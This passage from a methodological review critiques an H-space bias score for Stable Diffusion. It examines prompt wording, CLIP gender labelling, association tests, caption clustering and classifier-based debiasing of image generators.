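A likely reason for these mismatches is that adding "female" to a prompt changes more than gender. Zeng and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that averaging over seeds reduces the influence of occasional traits. They count traits that appear consistently as associations the model has learned. On this view, $\Delta$ measures whether "a doctor" is closer to "a male doctor", including everything the model associates with male doctors.

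This definition is reasonable and covers stereotypes that a count of women and men would miss, but it makes the score a poor substitute for such a count. Suppose a model shows "a female doctor" smiling at the camera, and shows both "a male doctor" and "a doctor" busy with a patient. The neutral vector will be closer to the male one even if half of the neutral doctors are women.

Researchers can test for this in the images. *Strike a POSE* (2026) describes a procedure that generates a man and a woman from the same seed, then has a vision-language model describe each picture without inferring the person's gender. The descriptions cover activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, attire, grooming and objects. Differences that recur between the men and women are used to score other images, and a positive score means a picture shows someone the way the generator tends to show women. Scoring doctors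 generated from a gender-neutral prompt could show whether the women among them look more like the results for "a female doctor" or "a male doctor". If they resemble the male doctors in everything but gender, that would explain the high $\Delta$.

Even if a model is corrected to generate equal numbers of male and female doctors, $\Delta$ could stay positive because the explicit prompt still produces a different kind of picture.

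### Changing the words for gender

If $\Delta$ measures a property of the model, it shouldn't depend much on whether the prompt uses "female" or "woman". Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other ways of stating gender and correlated the new scores with the original ones across professions.

| Way of stating gender | Pearson correlation with "female/male", SD 1.5 | Pearson correlation with "female/male", SDXL |
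|---|---|---|
| "woman" or "man" | 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
| "a doctor who is a woman" or "a man" | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| "she is a doctor" or "he is a doctor" | 0.84 | at least 0.96 |
| First name, such as Sarah or John | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| "Ms." or "Mr." with a surname | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Zeng and colleagues consider the score stable under small changes of wording. They attribute the weaker results to first names also suggesting an age and a cultural background, and to honorifics being a weaker sign of gender in the captions that models learn from. But in Stable Diffusion 1.5, names do no worse than pronouns. The explanation also doesn't account for the relative clause result in SDXL, since "who is a woman" suggests no more about age or culture than "woman" does. Zeng and colleagues treat that result as evidence that SDXL is more sensitive to wording. They may be right, but if each correlation is based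 on only ten professions, most of the differences between them could be chance. With ten professions, the 95% interval for the SDXL honorifics correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.86.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, for two reasons. First, all six versions of the score use the same neutral form of each prompt, so an accident in the neutral vector, such as an odd composition, affects all of them and makes them agree. Second, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. If using "woman" and "man" raised every score by 0.02, the correlation with the original scores would be 1, but teachers would go from balanced to clearly male. The tests therefore support the ordering of the professions much more than they support the zero point or the size of a score.

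They also leave the neutral wording unchanged, which may matter more. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image* (2025) introduces a search in which a language model writes prompts without gender terms, while classifiers steer it towards wordings that skew the images as much as possible. The method relies on the fact that naming a place or an activity can influence which gender appears.

Gupta and Brown found that 76 to 83% of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL were men, compared with about 40% in the table above. Sampling error can't explain such a large gap. Gupta and Brown used general prompts, such as a photo or a headshot of a teacher, whereas Zeng and colleagues' prompts include a teacher reading aloud to children in an elementary classroom. The two studies also used different software to label gender, which may have contributed. For pilots, the difference is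 reversed, with 80 to 88% men in Gupta and Brown's images from the same three models and 98 to 100% in Zeng and colleagues' images. Many of Zeng and colleagues' pilot scenes are set in or around a cockpit. The experiment measures the default for ten particular scenes, and a profession may not have a single default that holds across scenes.

### Neutral prompts that state a gender

At least four of the hundred published neutral prompts contain a gendered pronoun:

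- a teacher organises a field trip with "her students"
- a lawyer reviews documents at "his desk"
- a scientist explains "his findings"
- another scientist presents "her research findings"

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a study of gender in training captions and generated images, counts such pronouns as explicit gender information, along with names and words like "lady". By that standard, these four prompts aren't neutral. The pronouns also make some of the gendered versions contradictory, as in "a male teacher" with "her students".

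The pronouns are probably left over from an earlier version of the experiment. *Decoding Diffusion* contains the same table of figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but reports that ChatGPT-4 wrote descriptions of men and women in each profession and the researchers then removed the words that stated gender. *SCALEX* describes starting with neutral prompts and adding gender later. If the order in *Decoding Diffusion* is right, the researchers missed a few of these words, and the scenes themselves may carry traces of the gender each description was originally written for.

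The pronouns have little effect on the share of images showing women. If the field trip scene accounts for six of the 60 images of teachers and all six show women because of "her", 54% of the other 54 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 still show women. For lawyers, leaving out the "his" scene would raise the share from 25% to at most 28%. For scientists, the two pronouns have opposite effects.

The score for teachers is more fragile because it is so close to zero. If the field trip scene had a $\Delta$ of −0.03, the other nine scenes would average +0.003, so leaving it out would make the only negative value in the table positive. Zeng and colleagues publish averages for each profession rather than scores for each scene, so readers can't recalculate the table leaving out the four prompts. The method is fast enough that repeating the measurement with corrected wording would take only minutes.

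### CLIP as the judge

The image shares depend on CLIP's labels. Zeng and colleagues use CLIP to compare each image with "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and take the closer one. CLIP's labels matched their hand labels for 96% of 1,800 images from their experiments. The method is common, and *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) lists seven earlier studies that used it.

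A 4% error rate is too small to explain why the share of women ranges from 0 to 60% across professions. Even if every error labelled a woman as a man, the overall share of women would be only about four points too low. But the errors are probably not spread evenly. If CLIP labelled 4% of men as women in every profession, it would have labelled about five of SDXL's 120 pilots and construction workers as women. It labelled none of them as women, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The errors are probably either more common in other scenes or mostly women labelled as men.

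Covered faces are a plausible source of such mistakes. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, tested CLIP on 11,299 frontal photographs of real people. With the full face visible, it was right 95.54% of the time. With only the area around the eyes visible, its answers were strongly skewed towards men, and accuracy reached only 85.29% even with an adjusted decision threshold. Zeng and colleagues' scenes include a surgeon at work, a scientist in a clean room and a welder, and a model may well draw all of them with covered faces. Their images also show clothes and a body, which give CLIP more information than the eye region alone. Still, any error of this kind would make those professions look more male than they are in the images.

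Accuracy can also vary by occupation. On photographs from *VisoGender* (2023), a dataset for matching pronouns to people, CLIP identified women more reliably than men in most occupations, with some of the largest gaps for engineers and architects. If the same holds for generated images, CLIP overlooking women doesn't explain the tiny share of female engineers in the table. A single accuracy figure for 1,800 images can't show whether it holds, but separate figures for each profession and gender could, and Zeng and colleagues already have the hand labels to calculate them. In a similar check for *EquiSteer* (2026), two people labelled 600 images from SDXL and another model to test whether CLIP's disagreements with them bias the measured gap in one direction.

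Scenes with several people are another problem, because CLIP labels the whole picture. A female nurse next to a male doctor could lead it to label the image female. Six of the ten teacher prompts mention students or children, and four of the doctor prompts mention a patient, a nurse, a child or a team. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital professions in SDXL and five other models, labelled all its images by hand and replaced those that couldn't be classified, mainly because they showed two people or nobody. It replaced only 68 of 15,000 images, but it looked for a single professional, whereas many of Zeng and colleagues' prompts mention other people. H-space has the same weakness as CLIP, since the cosine covers the whole grid and the nurse also contributes to $h$.

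Using CLIP to classify gender in the generated images also raises a concern because CLIP is related to the models being tested. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, and SDXL uses two encoders of the same type. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that it classified gender perfectly in photographs of members of the US Congress, but attached labels such as "doctor" and "executive" disproportionately to men in the same photographs.

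Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, traced such associations to the training data. They labelled the apparent gender of people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, then counted how often each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people appeared with images of women. A linear fit to these counts predicted 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias, both in CLIP models trained on the collection and in early versions of Stable Diffusion trained on similar data. A classifier and a generator with similar biases could make the same mistake, such as treating an ambiguous figure in a lab coat as a man.

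How much this matters depends on how many figures are ambiguous. *Beyond the Prompt* found no androgynous people in its images and describes the models' output as strongly gendered. For most pictures, CLIP therefore only has to recognise an obvious man or woman, and its associations with professions should have little influence. CLIP's relationship to the generator is a good reason to repeat the check with other software, but it probably doesn't explain the correlation.

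### Whether the U-Net is needed

The more serious gap is that Zeng and colleagues do not report the same score computed from denoised latents or text embeddings. Text embeddings take a fraction of the time to compute because they don't require running the U-Net. If they ranked the ten professions just as well, the correlation of −0.86 would show that the prompt encoder has a male default that carries over into H-space, and there would be little reason to extract $h$.

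*T2IAT* (2023) used neutral, masculine and feminine prompts for each occupation and generated 100 images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion. It measured the association with gender in both the text prompts and the images to see whether generation amplifies a stereotype already in the text. Measuring the same association in H-space, as a stage between the two, would show whether $h$ matches the images more closely than the text does.

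A strong correlation is easy to obtain with professions as different as teachers and pilots. Gupta and Brown list the share of women in the US workforce for five of the ten professions: 74% for teachers, 48% for scientists, 16% for engineers, 9% for pilots and 4% for construction workers. Across these five, the image shares from Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlate at about 0.99 with the workforce figures and at −0.99 with $\Delta$. So government statistics, which require no access to the model, correlate with the image shares as strongly as the H-space measure does here. A harder test would use professions where the model departs from the workforce, such as social workers. Women hold 82% of those jobs in the United States but make up about a fifth of the images in Gupta and Brown's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL.

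### Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SDXL

All ten professions have a higher $\Delta$ in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the average almost doubles, from 0.023 to 0.044. Zeng and colleagues conclude that SDXL has the stronger gender bias. This doesn't follow from the scores alone, because distances in grids of different shape aren't directly comparable. In the blend model, $\Delta$ also grows if SDXL separates men and women more sharply, even if the default stays the same.

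Nearly equal $\Delta$ scores can go with different shares of women. Farmers in SDXL score 0.0472 and pilots in Stable Diffusion 1.5 score 0.0470, but 6 of the 60 farmers are women and only 1 of the 60 pilots is. Across the ten professions, the change in $\Delta$ from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL and the change in the share of women have a correlation of only −0.13. The share of women fell most among doctors, from 45% to 23%, but their $\Delta$ rose only by an average amount. $\Delta$ rose most for pilots, whose share of women started at 1.67% and could hardly fall further, so the weak correlation is partly a floor effect.

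The images do support the conclusion that SDXL skews more male, at least modestly. Across all ten professions, the share of women falls from 22.0% to 15.3%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance if the 600 images per model are independent. The share falls in eight professions and rises slightly for teachers and engineers. Gupta and Brown found a shift in the same direction with other prompts and software, from 77.0% men to 81.0%, but the effect size was only 0.050 by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. They also ran SDXL at 512 by 512 pixels, well below its usual size, which may have affected its output.

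Counting is still the safer way to compare models, because a percentage of women means the same thing whichever network produced the images. $\Delta$ is better suited to ranking many professions within one model, with the important ones checked against images.

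## Ranking descriptions by social group and grouping captions without preset categories

The score Δ requires a male and a female version of every prompt, so testing which hairstyles, face shapes or expressions a model associates with men would mean writing two extra versions of each description. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compare many descriptions, which they call descriptors, with a few fixed prompts, such as "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". They then rank the descriptors by how close they are to each group. The idea comes from tests for bias in language models.

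### Association tests for words and sentences

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to look for stereotypes in such embeddings. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words $A$ and unpleasant words $B$, the test computes

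$$s(w, A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The first term is the word's average cosine with the pleasant words and the second is its average cosine with the unpleasant ones, so a positive value means that the word is closer to the pleasant set. The test then compares two sets of target words, such as flowers $X$ and insects $Y$, and expresses the gap as an effect size:

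$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\bar s_X - \bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average scores of the two target sets, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across all target words.

The test checks whether chance could explain the gap by repeatedly splitting the target words at random into two equal sets. The p-value is the share of these splits that produce a larger gap than the observed one.

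Caliskan and colleagues found that embeddings trained on web text reproduced associations that psychologists had measured in people. They described some as morally neutral, such as flowers being pleasant and insects unpleasant, and some as problematic, such as those about race. They called others "veridical" because they reflect the actual distribution of men and women across careers.

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended the test to whole sentences and named the new version SEAT. They put the words into plain templates such as "This is Katie" and compared the resulting vectors in each of seven language models. Some results made them doubt the test. Testing whether a model links men with maths and women with art should give a similar result when science replaces maths, but BERT's p-values were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science,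 and GPT's were 0.89 and 0.0001. Among three tests of racial associations in ELMo, the one with the most words should have been the most sensitive, but its p-value was 1, while the one with the fewest words had a p-value of 0.0001.

May and colleagues offered two explanations: the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or cosine similarity may not suit these models. They also warned that SEAT can detect a bias but can't show that a model has none. In the single-word version, BERT showed no significant preference for flowers over insects, which probably reflects the test's limitations more than BERT's associations. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, a 2024 study of BERT, later called SEAT ineffective for that model and reported erratic results when the templates included more context.

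Zeng and colleagues' ranking is closely related to these tests. If each attribute set contains only one prompt, $s$ becomes

$$\cos(h_i, h_m) - \cos(h_i, h_f) = d(h_i, h_f) - d(h_i, h_m)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for descriptor $i$. This is the score they use to rank descriptors by gender. It keeps the comparison but drops two safeguards, the averaging over several words for each group and the permutation test. If the prompt for a man happens to produce mostly bearded men, every descriptor with a beard moves closer to "man". Using ten different prompts for each group would reduce that risk at little cost.

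### Distances relative to the other groups

Ranking descriptors by their raw distance to one group would be misleading. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a descriptor that produces a black-and-white picture while the group prompts produce colour pictures. The descriptor is then far from every group, although it may still be much closer to one than to the others. They correct for this by subtracting the descriptor's average distance to all $n$ groups:

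$$d'_{i,j} = d_{i,j} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_{i,k}$$

Here $d_{i,j}$ is the distance between descriptor $i$ and group $j$. A negative result means that the descriptor is closer to this group than to the average group. Some invented distances for three groups show the effect:

| Descriptor | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Average | Centred score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
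| Curly afro | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Long waves | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Buzz cut, in black and white | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

The buzz cut is the descriptor furthest from group A by raw distance. But it is even further from B and C, so after centring it ranks second for A, ahead of the long waves.

The supplement to *SCALEX* repeats the formula but describes the average as the mean of the distances for group $j$, which would be the average of a column rather than a row. For group A this mean is 0.50, and subtracting it gives −0.20, 0 and +0.20, which leaves the descriptors in the same order as the raw distances. Subtracting the same number from every descriptor's distance never changes the order, so this version would not solve the black-and-white problem. The description is probably a slip, because the formula averages over groups in both the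 paper and the supplement, but a program written from the description would produce the wrong ranking.

For race, Zeng and colleagues subtract the average of the other groups instead of the average of all groups. This multiplies every score by $n/(n-1)$ and leaves the order unchanged. The afro in the example would score −0.225 instead of −0.15.

They also tried two other normalisations. One divides the centred score by the standard deviation of the distances. If the standard deviation is taken across groups, the buzz cut scores −1.41 and the afro −1.22, so the buzz cut ranks above the afro even though its advantage is smaller. A descriptor that was closer to A by only 0.001 could rank just as high. With two groups, every descriptor would score +1 or −1, so the scores could not be used to rank them.

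The other alternative is to run a principal component analysis on the group vectors and measure cosine distance only along the directions in which the groups differ most. This should remove differences in colour or background that are unrelated to the groups. But it assumes that those directions are meaningful, and Zeng and colleagues point out that they may not be.

Dividing by the standard deviation produced rankings similar to plain centring. The projection often produced very different rankings, although the descriptors at the two ends mostly stayed the same. Zeng and colleagues chose plain centring because it is simple and needs fewer assumptions. Checking which normalisation best predicts the generated images would be a better way to choose than comparing the rankings with one another, as they did. Until someone does that, only the ends of a ranking are worth interpreting.

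### Hairstyles ranked by gender and race

ChatGPT wrote 240 descriptors for the experiment, 20 in each of 12 categories such as hair, eyes, chin and expression. The published examples come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and are all hairstyles, in prompts that begin "A photo portrait of a person with".

| Comparison | Hairstyle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (positive = closer to "man") | Bald, with a well-groomed beard | +0.201 |
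| | Slicked back, with a sharp undercut | +0.119 |
| | Shoulder-length, loose waves | −0.186 |
| | Shoulder-length, soft curls | −0.208 |
| Race (negative = closer to "African") | Curly afro | −0.231 |
| | Buzz cut, clean-shaven | −0.190 |
| | Long dreadlocks, half tied up | −0.187 |
| | Long waves, dark brown fading to blonde | +0.269 |

The gender scores are several times larger than those for professions, which were at most 0.047 in the same model. That isn't surprising, since a portrait is mostly face and hair.

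Zeng and colleagues generated images from the descriptors, labeled them with CLIP, and found a strong correlation between the gender score and the share of images labeled as women. This is good evidence that the score tracks apparent gender, but not evidence of a stereotype, because CLIP would presumably label almost any bearded person a man. They report no similar check for race.

The most interesting result in the race ranking is the buzz cut, which isn't specifically African and may reflect gender more than race. ChatGPT's summary of the gender ranking puts buzz cuts on the male side, and the hairstyle furthest from "African" is long and wavy, which the gender ranking associates with women. If the prompt for an African person mostly produced men, and the prompts for other races produced more women, the race ranking would partly be a gender ranking. Separate prompts for African men and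 African women would show whether this happened. In related work on language models, May and colleagues argue that stereotypes of black women can't be predicted by adding up racism and sexism.

### Stereotypes and the meanings of words

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), an early paper on gender bias in word embeddings, separates associations that hold by definition from stereotypes. Its list of 218 gender-specific words includes "beard" and "beards", with a note that bearded women exist. By that standard, the top result in the gender ranking mostly reflects the meaning of "beard" rather than a stereotype. The same applies to the whole facial hair category, which supplies 20 of the 240 descriptors. Baldness might be different, but the top descriptor combines it with a beard, so its score can't show what baldness contributes.

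Long hair is harder to classify. It isn't part of the definition of a woman, but in many countries more women than men have it, so the association may be veridical in Caliskan and colleagues' sense. People also disagree about such cases. When the word-embedding study asked ten crowd workers about the analogy "she is to ponytail as he is to mustache", four called it a stereotype and two called it appropriate.

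Another problem with the afro and dreadlocks examples is that the score is relative. An afro can be closer to "African" than to any other group even if the model rarely draws African people with afros. The model would be stereotyping if it gave nearly everyone in the group the same hairstyle, and checking for that requires looking at images generated from prompts that don't mention hair.

Descriptors about character would be more revealing. If "a look of quiet determination" ranked close to men, the meaning of the words couldn't explain it. But some of ChatGPT's descriptors would confound this test. The list was meant to be gender-neutral, yet one descriptor mentions a chin "that enhances the masculine structure of the face" and another a "feminine silhouette". Others combine a trait with a judgement, such as a jutting chin that looks determined and confident. Before seeing any scores, a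 researcher could set aside the descriptors that are gendered by definition and split the mixed ones, then report the rest separately.

### Grouping captions

A ranking can only include traits that someone, or ChatGPT, thought to list. To look for unexpected associations, Zeng and colleagues start from existing image captions:

1. Extract an H-space vector for every caption.
2. Use t-SNE to arrange the vectors on a flat map.
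3. Use a program called HDBSCAN to find clusters. It looks for regions where points lie close together and treats isolated points as noise, so nobody has to fix the number of clusters in advance.
4. Have a language model read the captions in each cluster and describe what they have in common.

Their main example uses 24,700 captions from *Food-500 Cap*, a food dataset by Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2023). Many of the clusters are predictable, such as sandwiches, pies, salads and stir-fried noodles. Others surprised the researchers, including one whose captions shared only a square plate and another with rectangular plates. Zeng and colleagues conclude that geometry is very important in the model, perhaps more important than ingredients, and that the model distinguishes squares from rectangles.

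On a map limited to soups, "chicken soup" and "chicken noodle soup" overlapped heavily, while cream of mushroom and cream of broccoli were clearly separate. Asian soups were towards the top and Western soups towards the bottom. The researchers took this as a hint that the model represents culture.

They also mapped 500,000 captions drawn at random from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The 13 clusters they name include weddings, phone cases, bathrooms, basketball, boots, posters and group photos. The cluster numbers go up to at least 284, so these 13 are a small selection.

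Both maps suggest that H-space separates kinds of objects and scenes, but neither tests for social bias. A cluster of Asian soups, for example, is not evidence of prejudice. Ma and colleagues tested performance with the same food dataset and found that nine models, including Stable Diffusion, handled Asian dishes markedly worse than European and American ones. A map of captions can't show that gap because it doesn't measure quality.

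With some extra work, a researcher could use the LAION captions to test for social bias. They could take the clusters about people, remove the captions that state a gender, and use the descriptor score to compare each cluster's remaining captions with "man" and "woman". The clusters about weddings and basketball would be obvious places to start.

### Reading distances off the map

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the distances between clusters show which concepts the model considers similar. On a t-SNE map, that is unsafe. The method converts the distances between the original vectors into probabilities $P_{ij}$ that points $i$ and $j$ are neighbours. It does the same for positions on the map, giving $Q_{ij}$, and then moves the points around to minimise

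$$\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

The sum mainly penalises separating close neighbours, so minimising it does little to preserve long distances. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) used simple artificial data to show that the sizes of clusters mean nothing and the gaps between them may mean nothing. Even a map of 500 random points seemed to contain clusters when perplexity, roughly the expected number of close neighbours, was set to 2. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of how researchers use such maps, found that they often make the mistake of interpreting distances between clusters. The positions of the Asian and Western soups are therefore weak evidence.

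The map can't show how distinct the clusters are either. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same amount to every squared distance between points doesn't change which maps t-SNE can produce. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within clusters and 4 between them, so points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 104. The distances are now 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of 1.5%, yet t-SNE can still produce the same map, with clear gaps between the clusters.

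This could easily happen in H-space because each caption's vector contains accidental details, such as a particular tablecloth. In 81,920 dimensions, unrelated details tend to point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they add a similar amount to almost every squared distance. A map can look tidy even when its clusters barely differ.

Bergam and colleagues also proved that almost identical data can produce completely different t-SNE maps. In one demonstration, changing the distances among 200 equally spaced points by about 1% produced very different maps. The maps also don't show outliers reliably, because t-SNE can't place one point far from all the others and often puts distant points inside a cluster. Zeng and colleagues propose using outliers to find edge cases, which would be safer with the original vectors.

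### Settings and seeds

Zeng and colleagues avoided these distortions by running HDBSCAN on the full vectors and using the map only for display. But HDBSCAN's results depend on its settings. In an example using images of handwritten digits, from the documentation of hdbscan, the standard software for the method, raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 30 merged some clusters, and raising it to 60 left only two, with most images classed as noise. A second setting, which controls how readily the program classes points as noise, also changed the results dramatically. Zeng and colleagues don't report either setting, so readers can't tell whether square and rectangular plates would stay in separate clusters with slightly different settings.

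The H-space vectors may also have too many dimensions for hdbscan. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program generally works well with up to about 50 or 100 dimensions, but its performance can drop significantly beyond that. Vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.5 have more than 800 times the upper figure. The sensible clusters suggest that the program found real groups anyway, but a simple check would be to reduce the vectors to 50 principal components and cluster them again.

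*Decoding Diffusion*, where the food map first appeared, describes sampling the vectors for a single seed. Repeating the clustering with ten seeds would show how many pairs of captions stay in the same cluster. A cluster that appears with only one seed may reflect the composition that seed's noise tends to produce.

### Caption wording

The square plates must have come from the captions, because the language model that described the clusters was given nothing else. Ma and colleagues required their annotators to name the dish in every caption and encouraged them to describe the colour, shape and pattern of the container. One caption describes a serving of tofu "in a long white plate". The cluster therefore shows that the U-Net responds to the words "square plate", as any usable image generator should.

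Dish names could produce clusters in the same way. The dataset has 50 images for each of its 494 categories, so every dish name appears in about 50 captions. The overlap between chicken soup and chicken noodle soup may come from shared words, but shared words don't explain everything, since cream of mushroom and cream of broccoli have at least as many in common and still separated. The text encoder might already distinguish them, or the U-Net might detect the difference in how they look.

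The first control would be to cluster the captions' text embeddings with the same settings. Any cluster that also appears there needs no explanation from H-space. For a finer comparison, a researcher could take many pairs of captions and measure how far apart each pair is in H-space ($H$), in the text embeddings ($T$) and in the generated images ($I$). The partial correlation

$$r_{HI\cdot T} = \frac{r_{HI} - r_{HT}\,r_{IT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HT}^2)(1-r_{IT}^2)}}$$

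measures how closely H-space follows the images once the similarity of the captions is taken into account. Suppose H-space correlates with the images at 0.6 and with the text at 0.7, and the text correlates with the images at 0.8. The partial correlation is then only 0.09, so H-space would tell the researcher almost nothing about the images that the captions didn't.

A second control, more relevant to bias, is to delete every mention of plates from the captions and extract the vectors again. If some dishes still grouped together and their images still showed square plates, the model would be adding the plates because it associates them with those dishes, as it does chopsticks with Chinese food. For social bias, the equivalent is to remove every word that states or implies a gender and see whether the captions still separate into groups whose images show mostly men or mostly women.

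### Summaries by a language model

Using a language model to summarise a cluster or a ranking saves much reading, but the model can add its own stereotypes. Caliskan and colleagues showed that even simple word embeddings learn human biases from ordinary text, and chatbots are also trained on text. In the hair experiment, ChatGPT both wrote the descriptors and interpreted the result, so its biases could affect both steps.

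As a precaution, Zeng and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to describe two hypothetical people, "Person A" and "Person B", from the distances alone, without revealing that one stood for men and the other for women. In its output, A tends towards a "cleaner, sharper, or minimalist look", with short or slicked-back hair, and B towards longer, more intricate styles with more curls and highlights. This broadly matches the published examples. But the descriptor closest to Person A mentions a beard, so the anonymous labels did little to hide which person stood for men.

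A better safeguard would be to shuffle the scores among the descriptors and ask for another summary. If ChatGPT still described one person as sharp and minimalist and the other as soft and intricate, the contrast would come from ChatGPT, not the scores. The researcher should also compare each summary with the scores themselves, since a fluent summary can leave out the main reason for a ranking. ChatGPT's summary, for example, doesn't mention beards.

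## Trained classifiers and interventions in H-space

SCALEX compares vectors exactly as the U-Net produces them to compute its scores. Other research groups have trained classifiers on H-space or changed its values during generation, mostly to get more balanced images. Their results bear on whether a classifier can predict gender, race or age from $h$ and, separately, whether the U-Net uses this information, so that changing $h$ changes who appears in the image.

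The first claim can be true without the second. Suppose $h$ had two values, both high for women and low for men, and the later layers used only the first. A classifier trained on the second value would recognise women perfectly, but changing that value would not change any image. A bias score based on the second value could still predict the images, but only as long as the two values stayed correlated.

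### Reading gender with a linear classifier

*Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Attribute Distribution Predictor, a set of linear classifiers, one for each timestep. Each classifier multiplies every value of $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sums into probabilities, such as 80% male and 20% female. The predictor averages these probabilities over a batch of images to estimate the gender split.

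To train it, they took photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and used CLIP to measure how similar each one was to the phrase "a male". They kept the 1,000 most similar photographs as examples of men and the 1,000 least similar as examples of women. These labels are called pseudo-labels because software assigns them. To get $h$ for a photograph, they ran the deterministic denoising process backwards, from the picture towards noise, and saved the middle block's output at each timestep.

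The linear classifier was right 92.1% of the time on average. Even with only 500 training pictures, it exceeded 90% at most timesteps. A larger network with an extra layer reached 95.2%, so a weighted sum captures most of the information the classifiers could use. But the task was fairly easy because Parihar and colleagues kept only the extremes, leaving out people with ambiguous CLIP scores. If they chose the test pictures the same way, accuracy would be lower on ordinary pictures.

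In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained similar classifiers on $h$ from a face model and from Stable Diffusion, with 1,000 generated images per group. Accuracy was high for gender, age and race, and rose as the image became clearer. They left out the noisiest timestep, the one at which Zeng and colleagues read $h$. The first step of a latent consistency model may well contain more information than that of an ordinary model, but these accuracy figures don't show it.

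A classifier trained on one kind of picture may also fail on others. When Parihar and colleagues moved to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier trained on the celebrity photographs was useless for steering, so they had to train a new one on 10,000 images generated from the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female".

### Steering with the same classifier

The classifier can also correct a batch of images while the model is generating them. At each timestep, the method compares the estimated gender split $\hat p$ with a target $p_{\text{ref}}$, such as 50% each, and changes $h$ to reduce the difference:

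$$\tilde h = h - \gamma\,\nabla_h L(\hat p, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $L$ measures how far apart the two splits are and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The second half of the U-Net then continues with $\tilde h$.

Because the classifier is linear, every image in the batch moves along the same line in H-space, given by the difference between the weights for "male" and "female". Each image moves a distance proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that it shows a man, so an image at 50% moves about 25 times as far as one at 99%. This is useful because faces near the classifier's boundary are easy to change. When Parihar and colleagues instead forced randomly chosen faces to a set gender, many came out distorted.

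They measured the remaining imbalance as the distance between the average classifier output and an even split. For two groups, this fairness discrepancy is

$$FD = \sqrt{2}\,\left\lvert p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right\rvert$$

where $p$ is one group's share. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it fell from 0.317 to 0.024 for people in general, so the larger gender's share went from about 72% to 52%. For doctors, the share fell from 75% to 51%, and for firefighters from 67% to 57%. The direction the classifier reads is therefore also one that affects the picture, which supports both claims at once.

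The same technique worked on backgrounds. Stable Diffusion tends to draw crows over land and ducks on water, and using a classifier for the two backgrounds balanced them in the published examples. So $h$ also contains information about the scene that the network uses.

### Clusters instead of labels

Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted to avoid choosing groups in advance, so they first checked whether H-space already separated them. They generated 2,000 images from the prompt "A face of a person" with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used k-means to sort the raw $h$ vectors into two clusters. The clusters did not match the men and women that CLIP identified in the images.

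A linear classifier can find gender in $h$, but gender isn't what separates the vectors most, so untrained distances may mainly reflect other differences. The k-means result doesn't carry over exactly to cosine distance, because k-means uses straight-line distance, but both measures use every value of $h$.

Their method, SelfDebias, therefore trains a small network $g$ to translate $h$ into CLIP's description of the finished image. For image $i$ in a batch, training minimises

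$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(h_i), z_i)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(g(h_i), z_j)/\kappa\big)}$$

where $z_i$ is the CLIP embedding of image $i$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. The loss is low when the translation of $h_i$ is close to its own image's embedding and far from the others. After training, the method sorts the translated vectors into clusters, which serve as stand-ins for social groups. During generation, it adjusts $h$ so that a batch spreads evenly over the clusters.

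With two clusters, which turned out to match gender, the fairness discrepancy fell from 0.317 to 0.009. The clusters also transferred to other prompts. Using clusters from "a photo of a person", Vardhana and colleagues reduced the larger gender's share from 89% to 59% for doctors and from 93% to 53% for librarians.

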